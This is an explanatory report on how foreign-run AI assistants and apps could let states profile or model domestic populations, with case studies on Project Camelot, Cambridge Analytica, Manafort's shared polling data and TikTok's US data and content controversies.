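# Risks from foreign AI systems building detailed models of domestic populations

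## What a foreign assistant can learn about a population

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. Most people use one as a hosted service, which means the model runs on its operator's servers and the operator receives everything the user types. The operator is often a company in another country. Security analysts and some governments worry that such a company, or the state with power over it, could use these records to build a profile of a foreign population for espionage or propaganda.

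Suppose a railway engineer in Lyon uses an assistant run from abroad. On Monday he pastes in a blood test and asks whether the liver numbers mean he has to stop drinking. On Wednesday he has the assistant edit a maintenance report that names his employer and describes the fault. On Thursday he asks whether a presidential candidate wants to raise the pension age, and twenty minutes later he asks what happens to the pension of someone who resigns at 58. On Sunday he asks for help wording a message to a brother who owes him money. Without having to ask him for any of it, the operator now has a record of his health, his employer, his approximate age, a money problem and a fair clue to the issue that will decide his vote.

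Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share of French people aged 15 to 64 who had used a generative AI product at 47.8%, or about 20 million of the roughly 42 million people in that age group. Some of them use a French assistant, and many will have typed only a question or two.

Matt Freear, an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, described this risk in a 2025 RUSI commentary, *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*. He wrote that hostile actors might extract "valuable population insights" from chat data that a company stores abroad, because people often reveal their attitudes and habits without meaning to. He cited no case of a state having done so.

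### Profiles and population models

The engineer's week and the 20 million weeks could be used to build two different things, a profile and a population model. A profile is a record of the stated or inferred traits of one identifiable person. A population model is any data set or program that predicts how the people of a country, or groups within it, think or will react.

A profile of an individual is useful only if it is accurate and attached to the right person. An intelligence officer who approaches an engineer about his debts, and finds that the debts were his brother's, has wasted the approach and probably exposed himself. A population model doesn't need names, and it can be wrong about millions of individuals but right about the country, as long as the errors cancel out. Removing names from chat logs therefore does a lot to prevent profiling but very little to prevent population modelling.

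A population model needs data that cover the whole population, which even a very large number of users may not provide. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and quadrupling the sample halves it. Logs from 20 million people have almost no random error, but they leave out everyone who does not use the assistant. Suppose 48% of adults use it, and 60% of users oppose a pension reform, compared with 50% of non-users. A perfect analysis of the logs would put opposition at 60%, but the true figure is 0.48 × 60 + 0.52 × 50, or 54.8%. Logs from another million similar users would not shrink this 5.2-point gap. To close it, the modeller needs information about non-users from another source, most obviously an ordinary poll.

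Microsoft's estimates of AI use are a benign, working example of the problem. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang et al., 2025) describes how the company estimates AI use in 147 economies from anonymised data that its software sends back, adjusting the raw counts for differences in access to devices and for use on phones. The estimates measure one behaviour and don't predict opinions, so they fall well short of a population model. Still, they let an American company track, country by country, people's use of products that are mostly not its own, and they showed sharp jumps after launches such as DeepSeek's. They are weakest where Microsoft has the least data, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) carries a warning that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

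### Polls, feeds and assistants

Governments have long been able to study a foreign public by commissioning polls and watching social media. An assistant's logs contain different information from either of these sources.

| | Opinion poll | Social media feed | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People covered | Often about a thousand, in a sample meant to resemble the country | Account holders | Users, with heavy users over-represented |
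| Contents | Answers to the pollster's questions | Views, likes, shares, follows, time spent on each post | Questions, drafts, pasted documents and follow-ups in the user's own words |
| Timing | Set dates | Continuous | Continuous |
| Main gap | Whatever the pollster did not think to ask | The reason behind a reaction | Ties to other people, and any view the user had no cause to type |

The feed records reactions to things other people made. If the engineer lingers on a video about pensions, the platform can detect his interest but has to guess the reason. The assistant's log often includes the reason, because he explained his situation to get a useful answer.

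A chat log is only indirect evidence of what a user believes. People may ask about a party because they are writing an essay on it, or about a disease because a neighbour has it. Much of what they type is homework, code and office correspondence. A pollster who asks people how they will vote gets an answer, honest or not, but an analyst with chat logs has to infer it. Experiments are needed to show how well software can do that.

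Inference is easier when an assistant remembers earlier conversations, as several now do, because the product itself links details a user mentioned separately, such as a blood test, a pension and a brother. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) argued that an operator's power, which used to grow with its number of users, now grows with how much it holds on each one. He described his own assistant giving him, in a fresh session, an analysis of his blind spots that he found both useful and perplexing. He also argued that foreign entities that control such memories can shape individual choices and public debate. The paper is a conceptual essay with no data, and it leaves the measurement of these effects to future work. Still, it seems right that an assistant with lasting memory already keeps something close to a profile for ordinary commercial reasons, even if no state is interested in it.

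The record is also expanding beyond typed questions. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) writes in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* that, according to Google, about 63% of Gemini's users talk to it aloud, and Gemini can carry out tasks across more than 40 apps on Android phones.

The best recent evidence on how personal people's use of AI gets concerns the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend also reported more loneliness. Someone looking for isolated people to approach could use this correlation even though Gallup could not tell which caused which.

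A foreign assistant is unlikely to have a full daily record of every citizen. In the same survey, only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, against almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. Nearly half of the young Americans, Canadians and Britons had used it no more than a few times in the past month, if at all.

### Whose assistants people use

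The largest services are American. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes a November interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), though a monthly count is a looser measure because it includes anyone who opened the app once that month. In October, ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites, Gemini 24.2% and Anthropic's Claude 11.5%, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, relayed by 林. The three American companies together had 91% of the visits, though the count leaves out phone apps.

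Most of those users live outside the United States, many of them in countries where assistants are more widely used than in the United States. Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The figure was 33.0% for the United States and 40.6% for South Korea. Richer countries averaged 28.8% and poorer ones 16.2%.

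DeepSeek, the Chinese assistant that has drawn the most alarm in Washington and Europe, is used mostly elsewhere. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in the second half of 2025 it held 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America or Europe. Its use in Africa was two to four times that in other regions. This is partly because the chatbot is free and because American services are restricted or hard to get in several of these countries. DeepSeek is also often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). The shares in Belarus and Cuba may represent few people, since overall AI use there is low, and Microsoft's data on Russia is limited.

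So the foreign company that has the engineer's questions is most likely American, and the same is true for his counterparts in Seoul. For someone in Minsk or Havana, it may well be Chinese. If the danger lies in foreign collection as such, rather than in collection by one particular government, then all of these people are exposed.

### The four steps from chat to harm

Four things have to happen before exposure leads to harm. First, the service has to gather the data (collection). Second, a state has to get hold of it by legal order, purchase, pressure on the company or theft (state access). Third, analysts have to turn it into profiles or a population model good enough to act on (modelling). Finally, someone has to act on the result and get the effect they wanted (use).

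A failure at any step stops the harm. Collection fails if the engineer runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on his own laptop. DeepSeek publishes its models this way, so his words go to a Chinese company if he uses the DeepSeek app but not if he runs the same model himself. State access fails if the operator has already deleted the chats or stores them in a form it cannot read; otherwise, both Chinese and American law give the authorities ways to demand company data. Modelling fails if the inferences are poor. Even accurate inferences don't help a propagandist whose messages persuade no one.

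If four steps each succeed 70% of the time and are independent, all four succeed only 24% of the time. The steps here probably aren't independent, because a government that wants the data badly enough to steal it will presumably pay for the analysts as well. The chance that all four succeed is therefore probably higher than 24%.

Breaking the chain protects people only from harm that would have come through the assistant. A state that fails to get an assistant's logs can still buy, scrape or steal other data and build its population model from that. An operator under political orders could also slant its answers on, say, Taiwan for every user alike. That is a serious worry, but it requires no knowledge of the users, so keeping their data in their own country would not prevent it.

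### What a state could do with the result

The oldest use is intelligence. A foreign government can use individual profiles to find people to recruit or pressure. The engineer is a plausible candidate, given his access to fault reports, his drinking and his unpaid loan. To sense the public mood, it needs only a population model. During a blockade or a banking panic, it could count how many people in each region were asking where to buy fuel, or whether the army could call up their sons, and learn within hours what would take a pollster days.

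The assistant could persuade users itself, fitting its argument to the person in the conversation. Or its records could inform messages that people elsewhere write and deliver by other routes, such as advertisements or speeches. Microtargeting means choosing or writing a message to suit the known or inferred traits of its recipient, and it requires at least a rough profile of that person. A campaigner with only a population model can still test slogans on it and pick the one that does best with, for example, rural pensioners. None of this has to be secret, since embassies and advertisers routinely persuade foreigners in the open.

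An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or its agents to change opinion or behaviour in another country, typically using fake accounts and front news sites. A population model could help the organisers decide which grievance to inflame, in which group and when. They would still have to reach that group without getting caught, so proof that an assistant can change minds in conversation does not show that a covert campaign would work. Freear argues in a RUSI commentary that AI lowers the cost of these operations, because one system can now analyse an audience, write for it and distribute the result, work that communications firms and marketers used to divide between them. But he also suspects that the volume of machine-written material might cause more disruption than states or extremists.

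### Project Camelot

Governments wanted to model foreign populations long before chatbots existed. One of the best-known attempts was Project Camelot, which the US Army began planning in 1964 through the Special Operations Research Office, a research centre it funded at American University in Washington. The Army planned to spend several million dollars on social scientists who would build a general model of how societies fall into internal war, so that it could predict unrest in developing countries and influence its course. Latin America was the main region of interest. In 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, asked scholars in Chile about taking part and hid the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist then teaching in Santiago, had received an invitation to a Camelot planning conference that made clear the Army was the sponsor. He declined and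 showed the papers to Chilean colleagues. The Chilean press and Congress protested, and the American ambassador, who had known nothing of the project, complained to Washington. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it in July 1965. Of the four steps, Camelot failed at collection, because it needed Chileans to agree to gather the data and they found out that the Army was behind it.

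## Cambridge Analytica and the polling data of the 2016 US election

Project Camelot needed Chilean scholars to take part, and it collapsed when they learned who was funding it. Fifty years later, the British company SCL Elections obtained data on tens of millions of Americans by asking roughly 250,000 of them. Its American affiliate, Cambridge Analytica, sold voter profiling and microtargeting to political campaigns in the United States. Data about American voters ended up with a foreign firm, but the clients were American, so this was not a case of a foreign state studying a rival's public.

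### How a survey reached people who never took it

Nearly all the data in the Cambridge Analytica affair came from a paid survey, though most accounts begin with a personality quiz that spread on Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, already had a Facebook app for academic studies. In June 2014 his new company, Global Science Research, agreed to collect data on Facebook users in 11 US states for SCL, score their personalities and match them to voter records.

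The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described how the data was collected in its complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). The survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to take a survey, which required them to log in to Facebook through Kogan's app. This gave the app their birthdates, towns, friend lists and Likes (the public pages they had endorsed with Facebook's Like button). It also gave the app their friends' names, birthdates, towns and Likes, unless a friend's privacy settings prevented it. Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's app was old enough to qualify, which made him an appealing partner.

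At first, half the participants refused to hand over their Facebook data. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download their name "or any other identifiable information". But the app did collect each user's Facebook ID, a permanent number that leads to their profile. The FTC later ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people.

The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 people who used the app and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook's own figure was up to 87 million people, about 70.5 million of them in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. Facebook gave a maximum because it did not know exactly what the app had passed on. Kogan told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that about 30 million personality profiles reached SCL. He put SCL's payments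 for the survey at about $800,000, which comes to less than three cents a profile.

Kogan also made a real quiz, "thisisyourdigitallife", from the same app after he finished collecting data for SCL. He testified that only a few hundred people took it and that SCL received none of their data.

### From Likes to five traits

Kogan borrowed his method from colleagues at Cambridge. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Likes and test results of 58,466 American volunteers. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 components, which record the Likes that tend to go together, and fitted a regression to predict each trait from those components. They checked the predictions on people they had left out of the fitting.

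The personality traits were the "Big Five" of academic psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Kogan's survey-takers supplied both questionnaire answers and Likes, so he could train a model on them. He then applied it to their friends, for whom he had only Likes.

Psychologists express the accuracy of such predictions as a correlation, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. A later meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for all five traits, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

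Correlations of this size predict an individual's traits only modestly better than chance. Suppose someone uses the model to guess whether a person is more or less extraverted than average. If traits and predictions both follow a bell curve, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That is 63% for r = 0.40 and 60% for r = 0.30, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

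Politics was easier to predict. The same model could tell Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", meaning that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, it identified which was which 85% of the time. The share of correct labels on a list of voters could be different.

The scores that Kogan sold were at the low end of the published range for accuracy. He put their correlation with people's real traits at about 0.3 in an email that The Outline reported. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he told the British Parliament that the scores were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. He added that they were better than random guesses but worse than assuming that everyone is average on every trait.

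Predicted scores that contain some information can still be less accurate than calling everyone average. Suppose a trait and its predicted scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The average squared error is then 2 − 2r, or 1.4 when r is 0.3. Random scores give an error of 2, and calling everyone average gives an error of 1. A careful modeller would pull each score towards the average, which reduces the error to 1 − r², or 0.91, 9% lower than calling everyone average.

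Kogan's figures are close to what one would expect from the academic research, although he had good reason to play down his work by 2018, when two legislatures were asking about it.

Inaccurate profiles of individuals can still add up to a passable population model, so the scores might have shown that one state is more extraverted than another. According to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*, Kogan saw some value in the data for trends in large groups, but "for any one person, it simply doesn't work". It is less clear what a campaign or a foreign state would do with a map of extraversion.

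The political scientist Eitan Hersh doubted that profiling voters' personalities from their Facebook Likes would be much use. In *Responses to Questions for the Record*, Hersh (2018) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Likes probably reveal little about personality, and that personality probably adds little to what voter records already show about a person's politics. Two weak correlations combine into an even weaker one. Suppose Likes correlate at 0.3 with a trait, the trait correlates at 0.2 with being open to persuasion, and Likes carry no other information about persuadability. The correlation between Likes and persuadability is then 0.06, which explains less than half a percent of the variation in persuadability between voters.

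### What investigators found on the firm's servers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, carried out the fullest inspection of the firm's work. It seized or obtained 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. Elizabeth Denham, then the commissioner, reported the results in a letter to Parliament in October 2020.

Denham found that SCL had merged Kogan's data into a larger database of American voters by matching names, birthdates and locations. Anyone could buy much of the rest, including about 50 items on each of 160 million people from voter files and about 500 items on each of a similar number from consumer data companies. SCL had advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought may have been an exaggeration.

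Denham found no secret technology. The analysts had mostly used free, standard software libraries and tested different models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with people in the training data, but she judged that their accuracy on anyone new was "likely much lower". This is a common problem, because a flexible model can learn chance patterns in its training data that don't recur elsewhere. Some of SCL's staff were sceptical of the results and worried about what the company's leaders were claiming in public.

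SCL used the data to score voters on partisanship and on their likely interest in subjects such as gay rights, the Bible and the National Rifle Association. It could then group similar voters as targets for advertising. Denham thought this was probably the purpose, and suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but she could not determine whether any particular campaign had used any particular piece of Kogan's data. Kogan saw "almost no chance" that the data could have helped a campaign.

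The evidence has gaps. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) stressed that Denham's letter answered a parliamentary committee's questions and was not a full official report. Some of the machines were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. But a company that sold persuasion had every reason to publish a test showing that its methods worked. Hersh similarly argued that Christopher Wylie, SCL's former research director, who said the firm had "weaponized" data, was the person most likely to have seen such a test but produced none.

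No one has shown that a government obtained the data. Denham gave Britain's National Crime Agency reports of possible access from Russia, and found no further sign of Russian involvement on the servers. The US Senate Intelligence Committee, which was investigating Russian interference, could not get the firm's internal communications. Denham later told the UK Parliament that the committee had never asked her office for them.

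The data would not have been hard to steal. The ICO found copies in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, stored with little thought for security. Kogan had also shared data or predictions with the University of Toronto and with Wylie's company, Eunoia.

### Do personality-matched advertisements work?

SCL's models were too poor to show whether matching a message to a personality works when done well. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field test, which used three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people.

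From an older set of personality tests, the researchers picked out Likes that were typical of a trait, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. They then used Facebook's ordinary advertising tools to reach people with those Likes, without building a profile of anyone. In the beauty and crossword campaigns, each audience received some advertisements written for its own personality type and some for the opposite type. In the third campaign, the whole audience leaned towards introversion, and the researchers compared the game company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one ("Phew! Hard day?").

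| Product | Trait | People reached | Sales or installs per 100,000, matched | Sales or installs per 100,000, not matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty retailer | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

The usually quoted rise of about 50% in purchases comes from the beauty campaign. In absolute terms, matching brought in about five more buyers for every 100,000 women reached, and it made no difference to how many clicked. In the crossword campaign, the gain in installs came mainly from people low in openness, and matching had no significant effect on people high in openness.

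Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these were not proper experiments. A randomised trial assigns people to advertisements by chance, whereas Facebook's software selects who sees each one, learning which kinds of people respond to it. Two advertisements aimed at the same introverts may therefore reach different introverts, so a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the wording. The testing tools that advertising platforms provide have the same problem, according to *The A-B Test Deception*, a later analysis of online advertising experiments.

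*Reply to Eckles et al* concedes the general point but considers it unlikely to explain the results. That is probably right for the beauty campaign, where the extraverted advertisements sold better to extraverts and the introverted ones to introverts. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for one set of advertisements, that set should have done better with both audiences. To produce the actual pattern, the software would have had to favour the matching advertisements each time. This is possible, because it optimises each campaign separately, but it is a less simple explanation. The puzzle game is weaker evidence because it had one audience and two texts, and the calmer text may have reached people who were more likely to play.

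Even taken at face value, the results concern beauty products and phone games rather than votes. Hersh told the senators that most Americans already have a clear preference in a presidential race and that an advertisement rarely changes it. He also cited experiments in which voters thought worse of a candidate who mistook them for members of another group. If votes moved at the same rate as the beauty purchases, five in every 100,000, matching would have gained a candidate about 240 votes among the 4.8 million people who voted in Michigan in 2016. Donald Trump won the state by 10,704. This gives only a rough idea of the scale, since a campaign can repeat its message for months and switching a vote costs no money.

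Researchers have since tested political messages, including ones that an AI writes for each reader. The Facebook campaigns are weak evidence that Cambridge Analytica was important, because Matz and colleagues got their effect with tools that any advertiser could use, without the 30 million profiles.

### The polling data that Manafort shared

In the summer of 2016, a much smaller set of data about American voters left the Trump campaign. Paul Manafort, the campaign's chairman, had spent years advising pro-Russian politicians in Ukraine, where Konstantin Kilimnik had worked for him. According to PBS's *What a Senate panel's inquiry into 2016 uncovered*, Manafort shared some of the campaign's internal polling data with Kilimnik for part of 2016, and the two men met in New York that August to discuss campaign strategy. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference,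 reported that they talked about Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Minnesota. Trump won the first three by less than one percentage point each.

The polling data has never been published, so outsiders can't judge how detailed it was. Rick Gates, Manafort's deputy, sent much of it and has said he passed on only headline figures.

American officials became more definite over time about where the polling data went. In 2019 Mueller reported that the FBI believed Kilimnik had ties to Russian intelligence, but he could not establish why Manafort had shared the data or what Kilimnik had done with it. In August 2020 the fifth volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on Russian interference called Kilimnik a "Russian intelligence officer", according to Axios' *Senate report finds Manafort passed campaign data to Russian intelligence officer* (2020). The committee considered Manafort's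 willingness to share information with him "a grave counterintelligence threat", according to PBS's *Senate panel finds Russia interfered in the 2016 US election*, but it could not determine why Manafort had shared the data either.

Eight months later, in April 2021, the Treasury claimed that the data had reached the Russian state. In *Treasury Escalates Sanctions Against the Russian Government's Attempts to Influence U.S. Elections* (2021), which announced sanctions on 16 people and 16 organisations, it wrote that Kilimnik had passed "sensitive information on polling and campaign strategy" to Russian intelligence during the 2016 campaign. Andrew Weissmann, who had led Mueller's prosecution of Manafort, told Just Security that this was new public information.

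The Treasury gave no evidence for the statement, and it was unclear what new information, if any, it was based on, as KTVU's *Political consultant shared internal Trump campaign polling data with Russia in 2016* noted. Kilimnik denies being a Russian intelligence officer. Sceptics had already criticised the Senate report. RealClearInvestigations' *That Senate Collusion Report Has No Smoking Gun* (2020) argued that its public parts contained no concrete evidence for its conclusions. Large parts of the section on Kilimnik are blacked out. It is well established that Kilimnik received the polling data. The US government says he passed it to Russian intelligence, which may well be right, but it has not shown its evidence.

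It is not known what anyone in Russia did with the data. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, was running an influence operation at the time, using fake social media accounts that posed as Americans. Polling data could have helped its staff choose their targets, but neither Mueller nor the Senate committee established that the company had it. Manafort and Gates said the sharing was meant to help settle old business disputes and win new work from former clients in Russia and Ukraine. Even if that was Manafort's only motive, a recipient could still have used the data for other purposes.

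### One poll and 30 million profiles

A good campaign poll could be more useful to someone planning to influence an election than everything Kogan sold to SCL. Campaign pollsters ask likely voters in a given state whom they support, how firmly, and which issues or arguments might change their minds. Kogan's surveys also asked about politics, including party leanings and views on controversial issues, but he had to use Likes to predict how the respondents' millions of friends would answer. A poll also doesn't need to be large, since a small random sample can describe a population better than a huge skewed one. The pollster has already done the modelling, so the recipient doesn't need a team of data scientists or 700 terabytes of storage.

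Manafort could also share the campaign's plans, which no survey of voters contains. Public polls in the summer of 2016 had Hillary Clinton ahead in Wisconsin. A foreign government that learned Trump's team thought the state winnable would have known where a small influence effort might affect the result.

How useful this was depends on what Kilimnik received. If Gates is right that he received headline figures, they would have added little to the polls in the newspapers. Polls also go out of date within weeks, whereas personality profiles stay current for longer because personality changes slowly.

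For espionage, though, SCL's database would be more useful than a poll. A poll has no names, so it can't help an intelligence officer decide whom to approach. SCL's database attached a name, address and age to each personality score, and those details could be useful even where the score was wrong.

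## TikTok in the United States

SCL and Kilimnik each got their data on American voters through someone else. The video app TikTok collects data directly from its own users. The Chinese company ByteDance wholly owned TikTok's American service until January 2026. More than 170 million Americans were using it by January 2025, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), which upheld a law requiring ByteDance to sell or close the American service.

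American officials charged that the Chinese government could obtain the data TikTok holds on Americans and that it could secretly steer what they watch. The House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*, which accompanied the bill, made both charges. The second could be true even if no data ever left the United States.

### Who could see the data

The Supreme Court listed phone numbers, precise locations, private messages, viewing histories and typing rhythms among the data TikTok collects, drawing partly on press reports and partly on a draft agreement with the company. If a user lets the app see their phone contacts, it can also take the names, job titles and notes stored there. Some of those contacts will never have used TikTok, just as Kogan obtained the Likes of Facebook users who had never used his app but whose friends had.

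TikTok maintained that an American security team controlled access to this data. In 2022 BuzzFeed News obtained recordings of internal meetings in which employees said that engineers in China had access to American data in late 2021 and early 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that TikTok's press staff were meanwhile instructed to say that the company had never shared user data with the Chinese government and would refuse if asked. Two former employees later told Fortune (2024) that, for testing and troubleshooting, staff routinely shared American user data on internal systems where ByteDance workers in China could have seen it.

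The best-documented abuse came to light in December 2022, when ByteDance admitted that four employees had looked up the data of journalists reporting on the company, including Emily Baker-White of Forbes and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times. The employees, two in China and two in the United States, wanted to find out who was leaking to the journalists. They compared the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, with those of ByteDance staff to see who had been in the same place. They didn't find the leakers, and all four lost their jobs.

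This was a small case of individual profiling that included every step but failed at the last one, using the information. The company was protecting its own secrets. Neither this episode nor the recordings show that a Chinese government agency received anything.

### What Chinese law requires of ByteDance

The argument that TikTok's data could reach the Chinese state rests largely on Chinese law. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, although the agencies are supposed to get approval first.

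Specialists disagree about what China's 2017 intelligence law can compel companies to do. Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of China's security services, argued in 2017 that it gave companies a positive duty to help gather intelligence, whereas earlier laws had been mainly defensive. In an opinion that the telecoms company Huawei sent to American regulators in 2018, the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun argued that the law did not let the state order equipment makers to plant secret access points. The law's text gives this narrower reading some support, because it calls for cooperation "in accordance with law" and requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights.

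Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who founded the site China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that foreign critics read too much into Article 7, but that this hardly matters because the Chinese authorities have other ways to make a company cooperate. That seems right, since a company in Beijing can't challenge an intelligence agency in an independent court and depends on the state for its licences. Outsiders also can't check a company's assurance that the authorities haven't asked for its help, because the company has a duty of secrecy.

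A more practical limit is whether ByteDance's staff in China can access American users' records. If they cannot, an order to hand the records over achieves little. The leaked recordings were damaging because they suggested that the staff could access them.

### Did TikTok hide what Beijing dislikes?

On TikTok's main page, an algorithm picks videos for each user based on what that user has watched before. Because everyone sees different videos, a user would struggle to notice that a subject was missing. In September 2019, The Guardian published leaked TikTok guidelines that required moderators to remove or restrict videos about Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. TikTok replied that it had dropped those rules that May.

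Outside researchers have since looked for signs of suppression by comparing TikTok with its rivals. In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group linked to Rutgers University, counted posts under hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram had somewhat more than two posts for each one on TikTok under hashtags about pop culture and American politics. The ratio was many times higher for hashtags about the Uyghurs, Tibet, Tiananmen and the Hong Kong protests.

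Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Instagram is seven years older than TikTok. The age difference alone can produce a large gap in post counts. Suppose Instagram gets twice as many posts as TikTok on every subject, and a protest drew 50,000 Instagram posts before TikTok existed. If Instagram then adds 1,000 posts a year for six years and TikTok adds 500, the totals are 56,000 and 3,000, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1 even if TikTok suppressed nothing. The objection is weaker for the Hong Kong protests of 2019, when both apps existed, though TikTok was much smaller then than it is now. Outsiders can't easily redo the count, because TikTok restricted the hashtag tool soon after the report came out.

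The same institute used a better method in a 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Social Psychology*, led by Danit Finkelstein. The researchers opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, searched each for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen", and sorted the results by their attitude to the Chinese government. TikTok returned far less material critical of the government than the other two. Critical videos on TikTok drew more likes and comments than favourable ones, so user dislike does not explain the difference. In a separate survey of 1,214 Americans, heavy TikTok users rated China's human rights record more favourably.

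Using new accounts removes the problem of the platforms' ages, but other problems remain. Most people watch the videos in their feed and seldom search for "Tiananmen". Travel vloggers and Chinese state media may upload more cheerful videos of Xinjiang to TikTok, so the difference could start with what is uploaded. Likes and comments also do not measure watch time, which matters a great deal to TikTok's ranking. People who already like China may be more comfortable using a Chinese app, and the survey cannot separate this from the effect of TikTok.

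The results are consistent with deliberate suppression and are what one would expect if the 2019 guidelines had survived in some form, but they don't establish who caused the pattern or why. The American government acknowledged to the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States.

### Project Texas

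ByteDance answered both charges with Project Texas, a plan to isolate the American service under the supervision of Oracle, a software company based in Texas. Oracle's cloud would store American user data, and a new subsidiary with an independent board, TikTok US Data Security, would control access to it. Oracle would inspect the source code and check the app before it reached users, and the government could shut the service down if ByteDance broke the agreement. TikTok said it spent about $1.5 billion on the project.

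ByteDance negotiated the plan with the government through 2021 and 2022, but officials decided that it did not do enough to reduce the risk. One reason was the size of the code, which they put at about two billion lines. Oracle would have needed some three years to review it, while ByteDance's engineers kept changing it. Another reason was that the recommendation algorithm would still come from China. The Supreme Court noted the government's claim that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American user data there to train the algorithm. Officials also doubted that they could monitor communications between TikTok and ByteDance.

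These objections are about trust. A partial separation can work if ByteDance wants it to work or if an inspector can catch every breach, but the officials believed neither. The discovery, a few months after the talks stalled, that ByteDance employees had spied on journalists probably added to their distrust.

### The 2024 law and the Supreme Court

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA). It bars American companies from distributing, hosting or updating an app that a "foreign adversary" controls, and it names ByteDance and TikTok. The fine is up to $5,000 per American user, so an app store that kept offering TikTok risked a fine of up to $850 billion. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that ended Chinese control and left no "operational relationship" between ByteDance and TikTok's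 American business, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or agreement to share data.

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The appeals court upheld the law in December 2024 on both of the government's grounds, data and manipulation. The court wrote that the government acted "solely to protect that freedom [of speech] from a foreign adversary nation" (Fortune, 2024).

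The Supreme Court also upheld the law, unanimously, on 17 January 2025, but it relied only on the concern about China collecting users' data. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that target speech for its content, and few laws survive it. Laws that burden speech for an unrelated reason face "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important public interest and a burden not substantially greater than necessary. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny because, they reasoned, keeping 170 million people's data from China has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok.

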